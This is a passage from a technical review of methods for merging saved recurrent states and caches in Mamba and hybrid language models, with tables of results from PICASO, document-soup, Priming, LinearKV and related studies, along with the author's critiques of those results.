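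Editing the state made models name a new concept much more reliably than it made them use that concept. The best method pushed both the state and the residual stream from one concept towards another, and it put the new concept in the top five predictions in 426 of 446 trials in Mamba-1, 333 of 335 in Mamba-2 and 677 of 728 in Mamba-3. It also worked when applied to the state alone. But when the edit replaced Einstein with Newton in a question about the scientist's first name, the model often answered *Newton* instead of *Isaac*. In Mamba-3, editing the state alone gave the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing both gave it in none.

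The models also answered only 20 to 27 of these 90 questions correctly without any edit, so the low success rates are partly due to weak models. The gap between naming and using still matters for task arithmetic, because a sum of task states could leave both tasks readable and yet fail when the model has to apply them to a new input.

Wang and Reid edited concepts rather than tasks, but their word lists suggest a problem with summing task states. A state saved after 32 examples probably contains some of the words in those examples. Mixing a capitals state with a translation state would then also mix in words like Warsaw and *fromage*, and subtracting a state would also subtract such words. Averaging many states for each task before combining the tasks should dilute the individual words while preserving what the prompts have in common. The *State Soup* library has ten separate states per task,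 so it could be used to test this.

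## Merging recurrent states that hold documents

Most later work on combining recurrent states merges the contents of separate texts rather than separate tasks. The aim is to let a system that answers questions from a large collection save each document's state once, then load the few states relevant to a question instead of rereading the text. The merged state only has to supply facts, because the question specifies the task.

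Merging document states is a form of pooling, since every state serves the same task of answering questions about a text. It is harder in one respect than pooling examples of a task, because the model needs to keep the differences between documents. Ten sets of country–capital pairs all show the same rule, so averaging can cancel their differences without harm. These experiments can therefore show how much detail a state retains after linear combination. They can't show that a model would keep two tasks separate, such as naming capitals and translating, or apply one to the result of the other, because the merged states don't contain competing instructions.

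### Making the result independent of order

Liu, Achille and colleagues (2025), in *PICASO*, apply the single-layer joining rule to $n$ texts:

$$x(u_1\cdots u_n)=x(u_n)+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}A(u_n)\cdots A(u_{i+1})\,x(u_i)$$

Here $x(u_i)$ is the state after reading only text $u_i$, and $A(u_i)$ is the product of the decay factors from reading it. The state from the last text has full weight, and each earlier state is weakened by the decay factors of all the texts after it.

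The result depends on the order of the texts. In the earlier example, where each text's total decay was 0.25, joining the states 5 and 11 gave 12.25 with 5 first and 7.75 with 11 first.

When a search engine returns several passages, their order usually means little. PICASO therefore averages over the possible orders, which gives 10 in this case.

Ten texts have 3,628,800 possible orders, but the average over all of them is a weighted sum of the ten states, so only the ten weights are needed. In Mamba, each number in the state decays independently of the others, which allows a shortcut where the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of texts. A faster version averages only over cyclic shifts (123, 231 and 312 for three texts), and its computation grows in proportion to the number of texts. Shifts leave most neighbours in place, so this version removes only part of the dependence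 on order, but the two versions performed almost identically.

If every text has the same total decay $a$, both versions give every state the weight

$$W=\frac{1+a+a^2+\dots+a^{n-1}}{n}$$

This equals $1/n$ when $a=0$, which gives the plain mean, and 1 when $a=1$, which gives the plain sum. PICASO lies between the two, closer to the sum in parts of the state that fade slowly. In the example, it gives 1.25 times the plain mean of 8. Much of its advantage over the plain mean may come from scaling each part of the state better, not from how it treats order.

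Liu, Achille and colleagues instead argue that states are only safe to average when they are close together, and that joined states are closer than separate ones. In the example, the joined states differ by 4.5 and the separate ones by 6. Their general bound on this distance is missing a factor of 2, but they are right that the distance shrinks to zero as decay disappears. However, when the decay is equal, the two averages differ only in scale, so closeness alone can't explain why one works better.

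### Accuracy and speed of PICASO

The main tests use a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion weights. In the first, the model predicts the second half of a Wikipedia passage from the first half, with help from up to ten retrieved pieces of other text. In the second, it answers questions from MS MARCO, a dataset of search queries that come with relevant and irrelevant passages. Lower loss means better predictions:

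| How the model receives the texts | Wikipedia: reduction in loss (%) | MS MARCO: loss | MS MARCO: loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added texts | – | 2.42 | 1.79 |
| Plain mean of states | 8.5 | 2.04 | 1.20 |
| States joined in one order | 9.2 | 1.56 | 0.68 |
| PICASO, cyclic shifts | 10.1 | 1.52 | 0.65 |
| Concatenated text | 11.1 | 1.42 | 0.65 |

Without fine-tuning, PICASO achieves about 90% of concatenation's improvement on both datasets. The plain mean achieves 77% on Wikipedia but only 38% on MS MARCO. Most of the difference on MS MARCO comes from the decay weights, since joining the states in a single order lowers the loss from 2.04 to 1.56 and averaging over orders lowers it only slightly more.

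Preparing the merged state for the Wikipedia task was on average 5.4 times faster than processing the concatenated text. After fine-tuning, which doesn't change this speed, PICASO matched concatenation on both datasets. But the last column shows results for a model that Liu, Achille and colleagues trained to use PICASO states, so a model trained on concatenated passages might have a loss below 0.65. Fine-tuning also reduced the loss without any passages from 2.42 to 1.79, which suggests that the model partly learned what kind of answers the dataset contains.

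A third test, on OpenbookQA's multiple-choice science questions, is not sensitive enough to compare the methods. Accuracy was 38.8% without added texts, 40.0% with concatenated Wikipedia passages and 39.9% with PICASO, and the standard error on this benchmark is about 2 points. PICASO took 29 milliseconds, compared with 233 for concatenation.

Merged states also make it easy to remove a text. Liu, Achille and colleagues left out one passage at a time and picked the one whose absence raised the loss on the answer most. This found a relevant passage with a precision of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for concatenated text and 0.63 for the plain mean. Removing a text resembles negating a task but is much easier, because the database stores every passage's state separately. Subtracting a task from a state that the model built by reading everything in order would first require finding that task's contribution.

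### Averaging documents after fine-tuning

*Studying the Soupability of Documents in State Space Models* (2025) tests plain averaging more thoroughly, mainly on Mamba2-8B, which is a pure state-space model with 8 billion weights. Jafari, Wang and colleagues used HotpotQA, where each question draws on facts from two documents, and added irrelevant documents to make the task harder. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference:

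| Training | Documents in the test | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Concatenated | 15.4 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| None | Averaged states | 8.7 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Questions and answers, no documents | Concatenated | 52.2 | 42.0 | 33.0 |
| Only the part that answers | Averaged states | 51.8 | 38.8 | 28.0 |
| Full, with five documents | Concatenated | 57.1 | 49.0 | 41.4 |
| Full, with five documents | Averaged states | 55.8 | 47.8 | 38.7 |

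Training on questions and answers alone, without any documents, raised the concatenation score from 15.4 to 52.2 (third row), so the untrained model mostly lacked the right style of answer. The same could be true of averaging, so the jump from 8.7 to 55.8 is weak evidence that averaging destroys the documents unless training teaches the model to preserve them. Giving averaged states to the model trained without documents would test whether answer style explains the jump.

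After full training, averaging scores close to concatenation, with a gap of 1.3 points for two documents and 2.7 for ten. The model trained and tested without documents scores 18.8, so ten averaged documents still supply a lot of information. The gap between averaging and concatenation is wider in the smaller Mamba2 (2.7 billion weights), where averaging ten documents scores 28.6 and concatenating them scores 33.7.

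HotpotQA comes closer to task composition than the other tests because the model may have to find a name in one document and look it up in another. But the steps come from the question, and the documents supply only facts. A run without one of the two relevant documents would also be useful, because some questions may need only one.

The results with other pooling rules are another reason for caution. Jafari and colleagues trained one model to use the sum of the states and another to use the largest value at each position in the state. With two documents, these models scored 55.1 and 52.3, close to the 55.8 for averaging. Taking the largest value isn't a linear operation, and nothing in the model's recurrence suggests that this operation should preserve a document. Fine-tuning can apparently teach a model to read several kinds of merged state, so success after fine-tuning is weak evidence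 about whether ordinary states have a structure suited to addition. PICASO's results without fine-tuning are better evidence.

### When the number of pieces changes

A model trained to read a certain number of merged states can fail badly when given a different number. In one test by Jafari and colleagues, the model must give the value for one identifier in a long list of identifiers and values. They split a text of 4,000 tokens into pieces, encoded each piece separately and averaged the states. A model fine-tuned separately for concatenation scored 85.8%.

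| Pieces in training | 2 in the test (%) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.0 | 79.8 | 45.7 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 88.6 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 29.1 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 81.4 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 71.5 | 15.8 |

Across the columns, each piece gets shorter and its share of the average falls from a half to one thirty-second. The total amount of text stays the same, so the collapse can't be due to the state running out of capacity. The question, which the model reads after the averaging, still enters the state at full weight.

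PICASO's weights should reduce this problem. Short pieces cause little decay, so the weights would be closer to a sum's than to a mean's. Testing them here would show whether the collapse is mainly due to scale. The same question would arise with task states, since an average of many tasks could fail because each one is too weak, even if the tasks don't conflict.

More training also helps. A model trained on 64 pieces of an 8,000-token text scored 39.8% on 64 pieces, 15.2% on 128 and 0.1% on 256. After further training on 128 pieces, it scored 39.0% on 128 and 37.3% on 256. The concatenation model scored 35.6%, but it didn't get the extra training.

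Averaging also did much better than concatenation on continuous passages. Jafari and colleagues trained models on RACE, a set of short reading-comprehension passages, and tested them on the longer stories of QuALITY. The concatenation model got 32.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, and a model trained and tested on the averaged states of four pieces of each text got 50.1%. The most likely reason is that the concatenation model did badly on texts longer than its training passages, while each separate piece was closer to the training length. But averaging also scored higher on RACE itself (63.5% to 56.0%), so the concatenation baseline may have been poorly trained.

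For a 32,000-token document, loading a saved state and processing the question took 66 milliseconds, compared with 963 milliseconds for processing the document and question together. The 66 milliseconds exclude the time needed to encode the document in the first place.

### Averaging and concatenating transformer caches

A transformer saves a key and a value for every token it has read, rather than keeping a fixed-size state. The model compares each later token's query with these keys to determine how much of each value to use. Jafari and colleagues padded ten HotpotQA documents to the same length and averaged their key-value caches in LLaMA 3 8B. Even with fine-tuning, the model scored 0.53% exact match, compared with 48.5% when fine-tuned on concatenated documents.

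The score is so low that the training itself may have failed, especially as it used a learning rate ten times smaller than the baseline's. (Mamba2-8B, after learning the question format, got 18.8% with no documents at all.) But there is also a good reason for averaged caches to do badly. Ignoring decay, a simple recurrent layer stores each key and value as a product $vk^\top$ and adds the products together. Averaging the states of two one-token texts gives

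$$\tfrac12\big(v_1k_1^\top+v_2k_2^\top\big)$$

which still links each key to its own value. Averaging the caches instead creates a single key $\tfrac12(k_1+k_2)$ and a single value $\tfrac12(v_1+v_2)$, whose product is

$$\tfrac14\big(v_1k_1^\top+v_1k_2^\top+v_2k_1^\top+v_2k_2^\top\big)$$

If one text pairs Egypt with Cairo and the other pairs Poland with Warsaw, the average links Egypt to Warsaw as strongly as to Cairo. The mixed example in the theory of in-context task vectors loses its pairings in the same way.

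Concatenating caches avoids this by keeping every token's entry separate, but the memory grows with the amount of text. Concatenation also lets each document's contribution depend on the query, whereas a mean fixes the shares before the model has read the question.

Concatenated caches still differ from the cache the model would build by reading the same documents in order. As *KV Packet* (2026) explains, each entry depends on its position and on everything before it. Rotating the saved keys corrects their positions in most current models, but *SemPIC* (2026) points out that this can't restore attention to text that was absent when the model built the cache. *CacheWeave* (2026) divides the existing remedies into two groups. Some systems recompute selected tokens once all the documents are in place, and others train the model or an added component to use separately built caches. *KV Packet*,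 in the second group, wraps each document in trained embeddings.

### Three rules for hybrid models

Hybrid models use attention in some layers and a recurrent state in the others, so merging documents requires a method for each. In *Priming*, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3 transformers into hybrids with three kinds of recurrent layer. They then extended the hybrids beyond their limit of 128,000 tokens, without further training, by splitting a long text into chunks of that length, processing each chunk separately, concatenating the attention caches and merging the recurrent states.

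In a Mamba-2 layer, each token multiplies the whole state by one number and adds a new product:

$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top$$

The effect of a whole chunk on an earlier state is therefore a single number per attention-like head, and PICASO's formula applies directly.

Gated DeltaNet, a delta-rule layer, also erases part of the old value stored under a key before it writes a new one:

$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}\big(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top\big)+\beta_tv_tk_t^\top$$

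Suppose that the first chunk stores 5 under the key $(1,0)$ and 7 under $(0,1)$, so that its state is $(5,7)$. The second chunk writes 11 under $(1,0)$. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, joining them gives

$$(5,\,7)\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+(11,\,0)=(11,\,7)$$

The new value replaces the 5 and leaves the 7 unchanged. Multiplying the first state by a single number can't do this, because it would weaken both values by the same factor. The plain mean is $(8,3.5)$, which is wrong for both values.

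Real keys point in many directions, so a chunk's combined effect is a full matrix. *Hypic* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the storage for this matrix at 32 kilobytes per head and layer with keys of 128 numbers, compared with 2 bytes for Mamba-2. The product of such matrices depends on the order in which they are multiplied, so PICASO's shortcut for averaging over all orders doesn't work. Averaging over cyclic shifts is still possible.

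Gated KalmaNet, the third kind, builds on the Kalman filter, a method for estimating a quantity from noisy observations. It keeps two matrices, $H$ for how much evidence the layer has in each direction and $U$ for the values that this evidence supports:

$$H_t=\gamma_tH_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tk_t^\top,\qquad U_t=\gamma_tU_{t-1}+\beta_tv_tk_t^\top,\qquad y_t=U_t(H_t+\lambda_tI)^{-1}q_t$$

Without decay ($\gamma=1$), separate chunks can be combined by adding their $H$ matrices and adding their $U$ matrices. For example, in one dimension with $\lambda=0$, the estimate is $U/H$. Suppose the first chunk has $H=1$ and $U=2$, which gives an estimate of 2, and the second has $H=3$ and $U=12$, which gives 4. The sums give $14/4=3.5$, which favours the chunk with more evidence, while averaging the two estimates would give 3. With decay, the Mamba-2 rule applies to each matrix.

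Averaging $H$ and $U$ gives the same output as adding them until the model reads more tokens. The layer sets $\lambda$ in proportion to the size of $H$, so dividing both matrices by the number of chunks cancels out. New tokens have a larger effect on the averaged matrices because those are smaller.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues used plain averaging in their main experiments because PICASO's weights did about equally well at 256,000 tokens and above. The formula for equal decay suggests that the two methods perform alike because PICASO's weights are almost exactly those of the mean. Even a part of the state that keeps 99.99% of its contents at each token retains only about three millionths of them after 128,000 tokens.

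The models with 8 billion weights scored as follows on a test of retrieving facts from texts of 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. The second row gives results with the attention layers' position signals rescaled, a standard method for handling long texts.

| Method | KalmaNet, 256K / 512K | DeltaNet, 256K / 512K | Mamba-2, 256K / 512K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text at once | 32.9 / 0.0 | 30.1 / 0.0 | 22.9 / 0.0 |
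| Whole text, positions rescaled | 64.5 / 32.8 | 61.7 / 32.2 | 50.5 / 31.5 |
| Merged chunks | 66.6 / 34.2 | 63.3 / 29.3 | 46.9 / 23.9 |
| Merged chunks, positions rescaled | 70.7 / 46.3 | 66.3 / 43.0 | 62.0 / 36.7 |

The combination is best in every column. At 256,000 tokens, merging alone is 3.6 points worse than rescaling for Mamba-2 in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it matches or beats rescaling in all three models. Their comparison also doesn't quite isolate the contribution of the recurrent states, as they present it as doing. Splitting the text changes the attention layers too, because each chunk then has positions within the range the model saw in training. A fairer control would split the text and concatenate the caches in the same way, but keep only one chunk's recurrent state.

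### One state instead of all of them

Two studies from later in 2026 come close to that control, in systems that reuse saved documents to answer questions faster. Liu, Wu and colleagues save each segment's full effect on an earlier state to join states by the exact single-layer rule. In the first layer of two models, the joined state matched the state from a full reading almost to the limit of numerical precision. Simply adding the states was much less accurate. Even if each token removes only about a thousandth of the state, adding a 1,024-token segment without weakening the earlier state leaves an error equal to 63% of the earlier state's size.

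The system also recomputes the first eight tokens of each segment to repair the attention layers. Across four hybrid models, its answers scored 1.71 points lower on average than those from a full reading, and the first token arrived 3.25 times sooner than with the usual caching.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *LinearKV*, asked whether joining all the states was necessary. They compared it with keeping only the last document chunk's state and discarding the rest. Both versions concatenated the attention caches and recomputed the same fifth of the tokens. The table gives average F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct answers, for one of their three ways of choosing those tokens:

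| Model | Recurrent layers | Full reading | All states joined exactly | One chunk's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-Tiny | Mamba-2 | 0.311 | 0.145 | 0.270 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | Gated DeltaNet | 0.392 | 0.315 | 0.310 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Gated DeltaNet | 0.551 | 0.473 | 0.468 |

Keeping one chunk's state worked as well as merging the states of all the chunks in the DeltaNet models, and much better in Granite. Keeping a random chunk's state worked about as well as keeping the last one.

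As in *State Soup*, stacking layers makes the joining rule inexact. Before recomputing any tokens, Liu, Qi and colleagues found that the joined states were off by about 1% in the first layer of every model, but in one deep layer of Granite the error was roughly twice the size of the true state. They suggest that DeltaNet layers can erase such errors in particular directions, while Mamba-2 layers can only shrink everything in the state at the same rate.

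This can't be the full explanation. Joining states by the same rule worked well in the pure Mamba-2 model that Liu, Achille and colleagues tested, and two of the four models in *Hypic* also fade everything in a head at the same rate. Recomputation may have lowered quality further in Granite. The recomputed tokens pass through the recurrent layers again, although the joined state already contains them. A Mamba-2 layer then adds them a second time, whereas a DeltaNet layer mostly overwrites the old entry. But the joined states reached only about half of full quality even when the system recomputed just 3% of the tokens, so double counting is probably not the main cause.

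In the DeltaNet models, one random chunk's state works as well as all the chunks' states together, so the attention caches and recomputed tokens must supply most of the information. Other hybrids can likewise answer questions about many documents even if their merged recurrent state holds little from most of them. The pure Mamba-2 experiments are therefore better evidence about what merged states retain.

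### What unrelated states have in common

Saved states may also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to their contents. *SINKSTATE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the keys, values and queries in three hybrid models. On text from books, a single direction accounted for 39–74% of their total squared length, and the most important directions stayed nearly the same over 64,000 tokens. The share was even higher on random tokens, at 72–90%, so the concentration doesn't depend on meaning. The state is built from these vectors, and 2 to 15 of its components, out of as many as 128, account for 99% of it.

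If those components are largely the same in every state, summing states repeats the shared part and averaging them dilutes what is specific to each text, as with function vectors from similar prompts. This would fit the HotpotQA results for models trained on five documents. The model that used sums and the one that used averages scored almost the same when tested with two documents, but with ten they scored 25.0 and 38.7, respectively.

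Sums of task states could fail for the same reason. Subtracting the average of many unrelated states from the sum of two would again be a simple check. The concentration also makes a high cosine similarity between two states hard to interpret, because the shared part could produce it even if the states came from unrelated texts.
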